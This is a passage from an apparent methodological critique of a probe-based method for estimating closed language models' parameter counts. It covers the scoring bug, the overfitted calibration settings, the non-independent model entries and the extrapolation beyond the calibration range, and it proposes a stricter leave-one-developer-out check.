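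*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the code for an earlier version floored the scores although the text said otherwise, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 to 1.5 trillion parameters. In a comment on the post, Li wrote that the settings had been chosen to give the highest R² on the open models, which were the calibration data. Even an accurate R² within the known range is little help in choosing the setting that extrapolates best.

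The check also doesn't cover two smaller choices. Li compared a line for all models with one for mixture-of-experts models only, which use just part of their parameters at a time, and kept the common line because its leave-one-out error was about the same or slightly lower (a factor of 1.52 against 1.58). Choosing between only two candidates makes the error estimate only slightly too low, though the other line would raise the largest size estimates by about 18%. For closed models that can run with or without extended reasoning, Li's table shows the higher-scoring version. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, which multiplies the estimated size by about 1.4.

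The 93 entries are not independent, because they come from 19 developers and some are the same kind of model run with reasoning turned on. When Li leaves out one model, its close relatives stay in the regression. Only a handful of calibration entries have a trillion parameters or more, and the largest has 1.6 trillion, so an estimate of 4.7 trillion is well outside the range where leave-one-out can test the line.

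A stricter check would leave out one developer at a time and use only the other developers' models to choose the landmarks, sort the questions, apply a written rule for outliers and pick the scoring. Most of this would need no new queries, because Li has stored the models' graded answers and can score them again. The check would still test the method only on open models. For the largest sizes, the better test is to fix the questions, the scoring and the line, then apply them to open-weight models with several trillion parameters as developers release such models.
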